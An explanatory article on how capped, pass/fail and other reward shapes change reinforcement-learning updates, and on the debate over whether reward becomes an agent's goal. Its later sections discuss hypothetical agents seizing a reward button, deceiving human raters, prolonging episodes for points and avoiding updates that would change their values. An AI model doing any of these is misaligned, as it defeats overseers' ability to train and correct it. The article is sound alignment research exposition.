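# Whether the shape of a training reward becomes the shape of an agent's goals

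## Reward, policy and goal in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, gets a numerical score (the *reward*) for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Researchers developed the method on control problems and games, and in recent years it has become a standard late stage in building language models such as those behind ChatGPT.

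The designer of a training process decides how the reward grows with success. The reward can increase with achievement without limit, level off at some point, or only mark the work pass or fail. Some people who worry about powerful AI systems hope that the trained system's goals will take the same shape as the reward. If the reward is capped, the system's goal may be capped too, leaving it little use for the extra money, computing power or control that an unlimited goal would make worth having. Whether this hope is justified depends on what a reward does to a system during training, which is rather less than the everyday meaning of the word suggests.

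### An agent asked for ten parts

Suppose a workshop has a software agent run a machine and asks it for ten parts. After each part, the agent either makes another or stops, so it can make fewer or more than ten. The agent's *policy* is the trained system seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For example, with six parts in the bin, the policy might assign a 90% chance to making a seventh. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the empty bin to the decision to stop. A *grader*, which may be a person or a program, scores the attempt, and the *return* is the total reward over the rollout. If the grader awards one point per part, the return for twelve parts is 12, whether it gives the points one by one or all at the end.

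Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is usually one prompt with one complete answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the two kinds of grader that matter most here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model on the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that compares a result with the known solution or runs code against tests.

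### What the update does

The usual way of turning scores into learning is the *policy gradient*. A gradient is the direction in which to nudge the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so as to raise some quantity fastest. In its basic form the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(\tau) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\tau$ for the rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its return, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability the policy gave to the actions it took. The baseline $b$ is a comparison level, often the average return of other attempts at the same task. The update finds the change in parameters that would make the rollout more likely and scales that change by the *advantage*, $R(\tau) - b$, which is how much better the attempt scored than the baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely,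 a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

Suppose an agent's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the probability $p$ that it makes another part, and $p$ is the same however many parts are already in the bin. At $p = 0.9$ the agent makes nine parts on average, and the gradient of the log-probability of a rollout of $n$ parts is $(n-9)/10$. The agent runs three times, making 8, 10 and 12 parts, and earns one point per part. If the baseline for each run is the mean reward of the other two, the advantages are −3, 0 and +3. Multiplying these by the gradients (−0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) gives 0.3, 0 and 0.9, which average 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the agent's average output rises from 9 parts to about 9.4. The run that made exactly the ten parts requested contributed nothing to this change, because its advantage was zero. The 8-part run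 pushed output up, because making short runs less likely makes long ones more likely.

The baseline is meant to reduce noise in the updates. Subtracting it does not change the average update, as long as it does not depend on the actions being evaluated, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to one and no update can raise them all at once.

The formula omits the workshop and the inner workings of the grader. The probability of a rollout depends partly on whether the machine jams or the metal runs out, but those factors do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. Training uses only the grader's number, which multiplies a direction that the rollout has already fixed. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), calls this multiplier the "gradient coefficient". A cap or a pass mark can therefore influence the policy only by changing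 the multiplier's sign and size from one rollout to the next.

*ARCA* (2026) describes a set-up, typical of recent training for mathematical and coding ability, in which a single multiplier applies to the update for every token in an answer. If the workshop agent happened to sweep the floor on its way to a good score, the update strengthens sweeping along with everything else it did. Over many rollouts, the effects of such accidents tend to cancel out, leaving the behaviour that regularly accompanied high scores strengthened.

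This procedure does not require the policy to receive the reward. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command without expecting a biscuit, because none has ever had one. The comparison with breeding is loose, since training adjusts one network by small steps and cannot jump to a distant policy merely because that policy would score well. Readers commenting on the essay also listed methods that do not fit this account well. Many algorithms train a value function, which learns to predict reward directly and often shares parameters with the policy. Some agents plan with an internal model that includes predicted rewards, and a design called the Decision Transformer takes reward as an input.

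A policy that never receives its reward may still have learned a good deal about it. A language model is trained on text about graders and test suites before reinforcement learning begins, and the task description may spell out what the checker looks for. The influential argument that the mechanics above keep reward from becoming an agent's motive is therefore disputed.

### The shapes a reward can take

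The *reward shape* is how reward varies with the amount achieved. For the workshop, where $n$ is the number of parts in the bin at the end, the main shapes are these.

| Shape | Example of reward for $n$ parts | What an eleventh part adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | $n$ | 1 |
| Capped | $n$ up to ten, then 10 | 0 |
| Pass/fail (binary) | 1 if $n \geq 10$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Concave | $\sqrt{n}$ | about 0.15 |
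| Set-point (homeostatic) | $-\lvert n-10 \rvert$ | −1 |

A *capped* reward rises with achievement up to a ceiling and is flat beyond it. A *concave* reward keeps rising, but each further unit of achievement adds less than the one before. Mathematicians would also call the capped reward concave, but here the term covers only rewards that keep rising. A *set-point* reward is highest at a target and falls on both sides.

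Practical graders do not always fit into one row. Lambert describes two common ways of scoring code. One gives a program 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, which is pass/fail. The other gives credit in proportion to the tests passed, which is a capped reward because the number of tests is finite. Lambert's introductory example of reinforcement learning is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. This reward is pass/fail, but it acts as a set-point because the thermostat loses the point when the room is either too hot or too cold.

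The order for ten parts has the same ambiguity, since "ten" may mean at least ten or exactly ten. A grader that checks $n \geq 10$ gives an agent that makes ten thousand parts the same mark as one that makes ten. A flat reward gives no extra credit for surplus parts, but it doesn't penalize them either. If the designer wants surplus parts to count against the agent, the reward has to include a penalty for them.

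### What counts as a goal

Textbooks use the word "goal" for something the designer sets. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the standard text by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which the agent's goal is to maximize a numerical reward signal. It also discusses the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. The paper treats the hypothesis as useful but limited, since a single number cannot express some goals, such as those that involve values one cannot rank against each other. Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns how to write a task down, not what an agent trained on that task will do once the task changes.

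An agent's *goal*, or *aim*, is what it keeps working toward when circumstances change. A *bounded aim* is one that can be fully met, after which more of the same thing is worth nothing to the agent. "Have ten parts in the bin" is a bounded aim, unlike "have as many parts as possible." An aim modeled on the concave reward in the table would also be unbounded, since each additional part would still be worth a little.

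A high training score does not show which aim, in this sense, an agent has. If the workshop always supplied exactly ten metal blanks during training, an agent that aims to make ten parts, one that aims to make as many as possible, one that aims to use up the metal and one that aims at the grader's approval would all make ten parts and earn the same score. If the workshop then supplied thirty blanks, the first agent would make ten parts, the second and third would make thirty, and the fourth would make however many it expected the grader to approve.

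Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of divergence in simple video games, as reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one game, CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which always sat at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it ran to the end and generally ignored the coin. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without that change, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to coins would have, so its aim was not entirely clear-cut. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, gives a general definition in which the agent behaves like a maximizer of both the intended reward and some other reward in the training environments, and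 the two kinds of behavior differ only in new environments.

Another of their games is more relevant to the question of limits. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and there the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned no reward and collecting them took extra time. The number of useful keys was limited by the number of chests, but the agent had never reached that limit in training. These were small networks that learned from pixels, so the result may not carry over to language models. It does show that an agent can pursue something without limit even when only a limited amount is useful.

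When several goals score equally well, the one an agent learns depends on what is easiest to learn from where it starts. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favor substitute goals that rely on simpler features than the intended objective or that come up more often during an attempt.

Some policies may have no goal. To tell which ones do, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's behavior, one in which the agent maximizes some reward function and one in which it is a fixed mechanism with no objective. They count a policy as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the observed behavior more probable. They could compute this comparison only in a small grid world. For a large language model, people have to judge it informally, by changing the circumstances and watching what stays constant in the model's behavior.

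### Three separate questions

People who discuss limited rewards often run together three questions that have separate answers.

1. Does the agent come to pursue reward? The workshop agent might steer toward points from the grader, toward finished parts, or toward nothing in particular, having only a set of strengthened habits.
2. Does the reward's shape pass into whatever the agent does pursue? An agent trained under a cap at ten may have learned that ten parts are enough. It may equally have learned to make parts, if training never gave it the chance to make an eleventh.
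3. Would a bounded aim keep the agent's conduct bounded? An agent that aims at ten parts and no more could stop at ten, or it could go on recounting them and guarding the bin in case one goes missing.

Anyone who expects a pass mark to produce an easily satisfied agent is assuming favorable answers to at least the last two questions. The first question still matters because its answer determines what the limit applies to. If the designer caps the reward at ten points per rollout, an agent that pursues its score on the present task can get no more than ten, but one that pursues its total score over all the tasks it will ever do has a goal with no ceiling.

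## What a cap, a threshold or a pass mark changes in the training update

People disagree about whether a limited reward produces an agent with limited aims, but they can agree on how the limit changes the training update, because that can be calculated from the advantages. Some changes to a reward don't affect which policy is best, and they are a useful comparison.

### Scale, offset and payments along the way

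If the workshop's designer gives ten points per part instead of one, every policy's average return grows tenfold. Adding five points to every return raises every average by five. Neither change alters how the policies rank. In the update, multiplying rewards by ten multiplies advantages by ten, which has the same effect as a step size ten times larger. A constant added to every return raises the baseline by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantage.

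The constant has to be added to the whole return. A bonus point for each part would add different amounts to different rollouts, since they vary in how many parts they contain. Under the set-point reward $-\lvert n-10\rvert$, adding a point per part as encouragement turns the set point into a cap. The total then rises by two points per part up to ten and stays flat after that, because the bonus exactly offsets the penalty for each surplus part.

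Designers often do want to pay for progress, since a reward that arrives only at the end gives a beginner little to learn from. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra payment that leaves the best policy unchanged, now known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every situation $s$, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ pays

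$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is how much a point counts for if it arrives one step later. With $\gamma = 1$, the potentials in the middle of a rollout cancel, and the payments add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every final situation has a potential of zero, that sum is the same for all rollouts. In the workshop the potential could be the number of parts in the bin. The agent would then earn a point as each part drops in and hand all the points back when it stops. A cap at ten does not have this form, because it takes thirty points from a rollout of forty parts and none from a rollout of ten.

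These results identify the best policy, but training may still fail to reach it. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found a case where a seemingly harmless constant interfered with training. They trained agents to defend a simulated computer network. One of their rewards gave 1 for each time step in which the attacker held no machine and 0 otherwise. Every rollout lasted 100 steps, so subtracting a constant from each step's reward takes the same total from every rollout and should not matter. On a network of ten machines, they tried constants from −0.5 to 1.5, and at first the choice had a large effect on how well the agents did.

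The researchers traced the problem to the software. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a reward-predicting value function alongside the policy, and the standard implementation put a single limit on the combined size of the two updates. The shifted rewards gave the value function large numbers to learn, such as about −12.5 for a fully compromised network when the constant was 1. Its errors used up the limit, leaving little room for the policy to change, and learning became "highly ineffective". After the researchers gave the two updates separate networks and limits and retuned some settings, nearly all runs in the easier conditions reached the best possible result whatever the constant. In the hardest condition the results still varied, with an average of 4.98 compromised machines at a constant of 1.5 and 2.69 at zero. In a separate test on a network of the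 same size, subtracting 1 did little harm. The invariance holds for the objective, but whether it holds in a particular training run depends on the implementation.

### Normalizing within a group

A method now common in training language models removes scale and offset from the update itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), a grader scores them, and each answer gets the advantage

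$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\operatorname{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. The method needs no value function, which in PPO is usually a second model of about the same size as the first, so the failure that Bates and colleagues met cannot arise by that route. GRPO also limits how far one update can move an answer's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference model.

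If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold. If the designer adds five to all of them, the mean rises by five and the numerator stays the same. But implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when a group's rewards are nearly equal, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. If the rewards differ by amounts no larger than that constant, their scale matters again. Implementations also differ in whether they divide by $N$ or $N-1$ when computing the standard deviation, a choice that *SPPO* (2026) sets out for pass/fail rewards. In a group of four, dividing by $N-1$ shrinks every advantage by about 13%, without changing any sign or ratio. The figures below divide by $N$.

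Normalization also limits the size of any one advantage, even when the reward is unbounded. In a group of four, no rollout can get more than $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73). If three runs make 4, 10 and 12 parts and the fourth makes four million, the fourth gets 1.73, only slightly more than it would get for making 40. The run that makes the most parts still gets the largest advantage in its group.

### Four rollouts under six rewards

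The workshop agent now runs four times, making 4, 10, 12 and 40 parts. The table gives the normalized advantage of each run under six rewards. The last column gives the resulting push on the one-parameter agent described earlier, when it averages nine parts. A positive push means the agent will make more parts in future.

| Reward for $n$ parts | 4 parts | 10 parts | 12 parts | 40 parts | Push on output |
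|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped: $n$ | −0.90 | −0.47 | −0.32 | +1.69 | +1.39 |
| Concave: $\sqrt{n}$ | −1.09 | −0.36 | −0.17 | +1.63 | +1.38 |
| Capped at 10 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.72 |
| Pass/fail at 10 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.72 |
| Capped at 10, less 0.1 per part made | −1.46 | +0.97 | +0.88 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| Set-point at 10 | +0.29 | +0.79 | +0.62 | −1.70 | −1.29 |

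With an uncapped reward, the update strengthens only the run of forty and weakens the run that filled the order exactly. The concave reward produces almost the same update, although it gives far less credit for the last thirty parts, partly because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. If an agent's runs make 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 parts, their square-root rewards differ by only about 0.16 from one run to the next, but dividing by their small spread gives advantages within 0.003 of the uncapped ones. Diminishing returns therefore do not shrink GRPO's updates as output grows. They matter mainly when the runs in one group differ widely.

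The cap removes the extra credit for the run of 40, so the runs of 10, 12 and 40 have identical advantages. The update strengthens the decision to stop at ten in one run by the same amount as the decisions to carry on in the other two. A pass/fail reward gives the same advantages here only because no run came close to ten without reaching it. If the second run had made nine parts, its advantage would have been +0.30 under the cap and −1 under the pass mark.

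The effect of capping the reward at ten parts depends on whether the agent can count the parts it has made. If it can, it has a separate probability of continuing at each count, and the update raises those probabilities up to the tenth part. After that, stopping and continuing earn the same reward, so the average update to that choice is zero and only sampling noise changes it. If the agent cannot count, it has the same probability $p$ of making another part at every stage. Its average capped reward is $p + p^2 + \dots + p^{10}$, which keeps rising until $p = 1$, when the agent never stops. Training therefore drives this agent toward unlimited production despite the cap, because never stopping is its only way to be sure of making ten parts.

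Even a small penalty of a tenth of a point per part, perhaps for the metal, turns the advantage of the run of forty negative, while the run of ten remains the best of the four. The set-point reward weakens the run of forty much more. It also strengthens the run of four, which fell six parts short, because the large penalty for the run of forty pulls the group's mean down to −9.5. In a group of more accurate runs, the run of four would score below the mean.

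An explicit penalty does not always make an agent hold back as much as its designer expects. In another simulator, Bates and colleagues compared agents that lost one point each time they restored a machine to a clean state with agents that had a simple reward and no such penalty. In 100 steps, the penalized agents restored machines about 86 times on average and the others about 66. The two rewards differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Restoring a machine also used up a step in which the agent could have done something else, so even the agents without the penalty had a reason to do it sparingly. The workshop agent, as described, has nothing else to do with its time.

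### What a pass mark teaches

For pass/fail rewards, the advantages have a compact form. Suppose a share $p$ of the group passes. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a pass gets

$$A^{+} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\text{and a failure gets}\qquad A^{-} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

In the workshop, three runs of four passed, so $p = 0.75$, and the formulas give the +0.58 and −1.73 in the table. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) explains that when passes are rare, the update strengthens each pass heavily and weakens each failure only slightly. When passes are common, it strengthens each pass slightly and weakens each failure heavily. For example, if one run in four passes, that run gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

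Passes and failures always carry equal total weight. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that $p\,A^{+}$ and $(1-p)\,\lvert A^{-}\rvert$ both equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the gradient for a question is multiplied by the same factor. The factor peaks at 0.5 when half the attempts pass and is zero when all of them pass or all fail. In those two cases the formulas above would divide by zero, but the small constant in the denominator prevents this, and every advantage is exactly zero because every reward equals the mean.

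A pass mark ends the training pressure once every run in a group passes. If four runs make 10, 12, 40 and 4,000 parts and all pass, the update leaves the policy unchanged, whereas an uncapped reward would push it hard toward 4,000. GRPO delays this by dividing each run's advantage by the group's standard deviation. If 63 of 64 runs pass, the one failure gets an advantage of about −7.9, compared with −0.98 without the division. GRPO therefore keeps pushing against rare failures long after most attempts succeed, which favors an agent that makes extra parts to avoid falling short.

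Where the mark sits matters as much as whether there is one, because the update needs attempts on both sides of it. One reward that Bates and colleagues tested deducted a point only when the attacker held every machine in the network, so the agent received no penalty for losing all but one. Across networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents trained on this reward ended with an average of 10.29 compromised machines, against 2.69 for agents that earned a point for each step with no machines compromised. The researchers note that such a reward gives an agent less and less to learn from as its defense improves.

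Without normalization or a baseline, pass/fail training multiplies the direction of each passing rollout by 1 and that of each failing rollout by 0. Failures therefore contribute nothing, and the update raises the probability of whatever the agent did in the runs that passed. Supervised learning makes the same adjustment when it trains a model to reproduce examples. The only difference, as Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, is that here the model being trained generated the examples. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, up to a change of step size, each step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, is a step toward imitating the agent's own successes.

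Imitation of this kind barely changes choices that have little effect on success, and it does not change choices that have none. Russo gives the example of an agent that chooses at random between two options, one that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5%. If the agent copies its successes for one full round, it closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy, because almost as many successes came from the worse option.

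The workshop agent, with its 90% chance of making each further part, reaches ten in about 35% of runs. If it can count and copies its passing runs exactly, it will always continue up to ten parts, since every passing run did. After ten it will continue with the same 90% chance as before, so it passes every time and averages 19 parts. The update is then zero, and nothing in the reward will bring the average down. If the agent instead has a single probability for all counts, the closest it can come to copying its passing runs is to match their average of 19 parts. Its next passing runs then average 29, and each further round adds another ten, although the pass mark is still ten.

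Mroueh derives a similar result for GRPO, with the penalty for drifting from a reference model but without the limit on how far one update can move a probability. In his analysis, the best policy at each round multiplies the reference model's probability for every passing answer by one factor and for every failing answer by a smaller one, so any two passing answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. This assumes a model flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities. Real networks share parameters across situations, so they fall somewhere between the workshop agent that counts and the one that cannot.

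Normalization also changes how much weight training gives to each question. Davis and Recht show that, with pass/fail rewards, several common methods each maximize an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For plain REINFORCE, that function is the probability itself. For rejection sampling, which trains only on accepted answers, it is close to the logarithm of the probability, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of its square root. If one question has a pass rate of 10% and another has a pass rate of 50%, REINFORCE gives equal weight to a small gain on either, while GRPO gives about 1.7 times as much weight to a gain on the harder question and rejection sampling gives five times as much. For a model able to answer everything, all three methods have the same optimum, a 100% pass rate on every question. Davis and Recht say they see no reason to prefer any of these functions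 to the plain probability.

### How shape changes the attitude to risk

Training favors the policy with the highest average reward. When the reward has a cap or a threshold, that may not be the policy that makes the most parts on average. Suppose the workshop agent can choose between a reliable machine setting and a risky one. The table gives the average reward for each setting in two such choices.

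| Reward | A sure 10 parts | Even chance of 40 or none | A sure 9 parts | 20% chance of 10, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 10 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Concave: $\sqrt{n}$ | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Capped at 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Pass/fail at 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Set-point at 10 | 0 | −20 | −1 | −8 |

Under an uncapped reward, the gamble on forty parts earns more than the sure ten because it yields twenty parts on average. Under the cap, the sure ten earns twice as much as the gamble does on average, because the thirty surplus parts earn nothing and the gamble can still yield none. An agent that prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average is *risk-averse* in that resource. The cap produces this preference only for gambles that could exceed it. For example, a sure five and an even chance of ten or none earn the same on average. The concave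 reward produces the preference at every level, and under it the sure ten earns exactly as much as the gamble on forty does on average, even though the gamble yields twice as many parts on average.

A pass mark can favor either caution or recklessness. If the pass mark is ten parts, an agent that can be sure of ten has no reason to gamble. If its best reliable option is nine, that option earns nothing, and a one-in-five chance of ten is better. Russo examines the same effect in a model with 100 options, where one reliably yields about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other 99 average 0.5 but usually land near 0 or 1. At a pass mark of 0.8, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, so copying successes finds the best option quickly. At 0.99, the reliable option passes about 1.5% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%, so copying successes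 favors the erratic options. Russo found that the true average fell when the threshold was too high.

The risk-seeking comes from the threshold, not from pass/fail grading itself. Russo notes that if returns lie between 0 and 1, the grader can pass each rollout at random with a probability equal to its return, so a rollout with a return of 0.25 passes a quarter of the time. The average pass rate then equals the average return, so training on these marks favors the same policies as training on the returns.

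When groups are small, GRPO can make an agent cautious about rare windfalls even if the reward looks risk-neutral, and the group size helps determine how cautious. Suppose the reward is uncapped, groups have four responses, and the agent is equally likely to choose a sure ten parts or a 1% chance of 10,000. The gamble averages 100 parts, ten times as many as the sure option. But in most groups no gamble succeeds, so the update strengthens the sure option and weakens the gamble. When a gamble does succeed, its advantage is at most 1.73, however large the prize, and successes are too rare for that to make up the difference. The average update therefore moves the agent toward the sure ten.

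### A cap on each step and a cap on the whole rollout

"Capped reward" can also mean two things, depending on whether the designer applies the cap before or after adding up the steps' rewards. Suppose an agent earns five points for making a large part and one for a small part. If the designer caps each step's reward at one point, large and small parts earn the same, but the agent's total still rises by a point with every part it makes. Training on video games has often used per-step caps, and van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that these caps lead an agent to optimize how often rewards arrive instead of their sum. If the designer instead caps the rollout's total at ten points, parts made after the total reaches ten add nothing to the reward.

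If the reward is capped at each step, a fixed number of steps also bounds the total, but that bound grows with the length of the rollout. Discounting bounds the total too. With the discount factor of 0.92 used in the cyber-defense study, one point on every step forever is worth 12.5 in total, though each further point still adds something.

Pass/fail rewards raise the same issue. A grader could give the workshop agent one point at the end of the shift if the bin holds at least ten parts. It could also apply the same pass mark every minute and give a point each time the bin passes, as Lambert's thermostat earns a point whenever the room is warm enough and as Bates and colleagues rewarded their agents for every step with a clean network. With the single check, the agent can score at most 1, and extra time adds nothing to its score. With the repeated check, the score has no ceiling unless the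 shift has an end, and an agent that can delay that end earns more points by doing so.

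## The view that reward reinforces behavior and does not become the agent's motive

If a grader checks the bin every minute, the workshop agent can gain by keeping the shift from ending, but only if it cares about points. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally will not care about them. Turner has a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory and works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Well over a hundred posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forums link to the essay.

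Turner makes one claim about motives and another about what a reward is. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake and above other things. He allows that they may develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward, as some people seem to. An agent is a *reward optimizer* in his sense if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, whether or not anything inside its network represents reward. The workshop agent would be one if it preferred ten points and an empty bin to ten parts and no points.

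Turner argues that designers should treat a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, not as a kind of utility function. In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that someone prefers. Turner thinks most practitioners read rewards this way, so that a point for putting away trash means that having the trash put away is worth a point. In his account, the point triggers an update that alters the network's computations, or, in his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On this view, designers should judge a reward function by the habits it builds.

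### The trash and the button

Turner's main example is an AI that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button each time it succeeds. To strip the word "reward" of its pleasant associations, he calls the button press a "cognition-updater". While the AI works, its network is processing the trash, the can and its own movements, so the press strengthens tendencies involving those things, such as grabbing trash that appears near the middle of its view. If the AI later learns that the button triggers the updates and considers pressing it, it can predict that doing so would make it press the button more often in future. But nothing in its history has made that result attractive, so Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button.

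One reply is that the AI might have been thinking that putting trash away leads to reward, in which case the same updates would strengthen that thought too. Turner grants that this is a path to reward optimization but asks why an AI early in training would think this. If the room happens to be blue, the AI could equally be thinking that putting trash away leads to a blue wall, and nobody expects it to end up pursuing blue walls. The comparison is fair for an AI that starts as a random network with no idea of reward, but much weaker for one that has already read about reward.

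The example depends on which computations an update strengthens. Turner's essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he added a note that this is not true in general, and he rewrote the passages to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction was necessary because a policy-gradient update adjusts whichever parameters would make the action more probable, and some of those may have contributed little to it the first time. The part of the original idea that survives is Turner's conjecture that networks learn most easily by building on concepts they already have. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

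### Exploration, selection and self-protection

Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee the reward-maximizing policy, so Turner has to explain why they don't refute his view. One method they cover, value iteration, passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches the agent's present position, and the agent sets off to get it. People mostly don't behave like this. The guarantees assume an agent that explores everything, but an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Real agents leave most actions untried, and training can only update on actions the agent has taken. An AI that has never pressed the button has therefore had no direct training toward pressing it. If it pressed the button by accident early on, the update would make a second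 press more likely, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it does. Turner thereby concedes that the outcome depends partly on how the designer arranges the training.

Training keeps whatever scores well, but Turner argues that this does not mean it will produce agents that aim at the score. His example is evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of one's genes that survive, but did not produce creatures that pursue it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always goes with reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin, is an example of this.

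Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that real graders make mistakes. Where the score doesn't match how well the task was done, an agent that picks the actions it expects to score well will outscore one that tries to do the task, so training can distinguish between them after all. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that an agent may come to want the task done from its first few examples, in which score and task agreed, and may then be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change its mind. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if the gap between score and task is large but confined to rare situations, such as the AI seizing control of its reward. He found it less plausible if small gaps are common, as when an AI that learns from human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will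 like. Finnveden's distinction seems right, and it supports Christiano's objection for much of the training that language models get.

Turner further argues that an intelligent agent has a reason to avoid the button. If it cares about clean rooms, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that cares about the button, and that fewer rooms would then be clean. The same reasoning holds for most other goals it might have. Turner thinks this is why most people avoid *wireheading*, or stimulating the reward signal directly. In the comments he gave the example of an agent that past training has reinforced for collecting raspberries, worth 1 point each. It now stands before a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it can predict that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may stay out of the maze and so never receive the larger reward in training.

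Commenters found this step the least convincing. Jacob Cannell pointed out that an agent able to predict the effect of its own updates could also predict the 100 points, and he bet that EfficientZero, an existing algorithm that plans with a learned model, would go for the blueberry. Daniel Filan doubted a similar story, in which an honest assistant avoids deceiving its raters so that it doesn't become deceptive. He wrote that training in a complicated environment rewards trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would lead the assistant toward some forms of manipulation. Turner answered that curiosity would probably become more selective with experience, but said he wasn't very confident of this.

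Even if the step holds, it doesn't make the agent harmless. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, said that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from giving it values it would not endorse.

### Selection instead of incentive, and many small influences

Sam Ringer made the same point in terms of selection in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (December 2022), which uses the example of a dog breeder. Ringer describes training as it would look to the model if the model were conscious. It wakes with no memories, takes some actions, falls unconscious, and wakes again with no memories and slightly different inclinations. It never receives anything. When an argument about AI has a model acting "to get reward", Ringer suggests trying to restate the argument without the word "reward".

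Ringer applies the exercise to a common worry, that a model trained on human approval will learn to deceive people because deception earns more reward. In one restatement, raters sometimes approve of misleading answers and training makes such answers more common, without the model needing any motive. In the other, training has produced a model with an internal goal closely correlated with the raters' scores, and the model pursues that goal by deceiving them. After the exercise, Ringer thought that deliberate gaming of the training process was possible, where it had once seemed certain. Ringer also goes further than Turner, claiming it should be obvious that no learned goal will be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. That doesn't follow, since a model can pursue something it knows about but never receives.

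If training builds habits tied to situations, a trained agent's values may be just as piecemeal. Turner and Pope had already proposed this idea as *shard theory* in September 2022. A shard is an influence on decisions, built by past reinforcement and activated by certain circumstances. In the comments on his essay, Turner describes AI systems in the early and middle stages of training as collections of "contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication", and contrasts this with a single line of reasoning about one well-defined objective that is active everywhere. The workshop agent might have one influence that the sight of an unused metal blank activates, another that depends on how full the bin looks, and a third that a supervisor's message activates. Its behavior in a new situation would depend on which of these the situation activates and how strong each one is.

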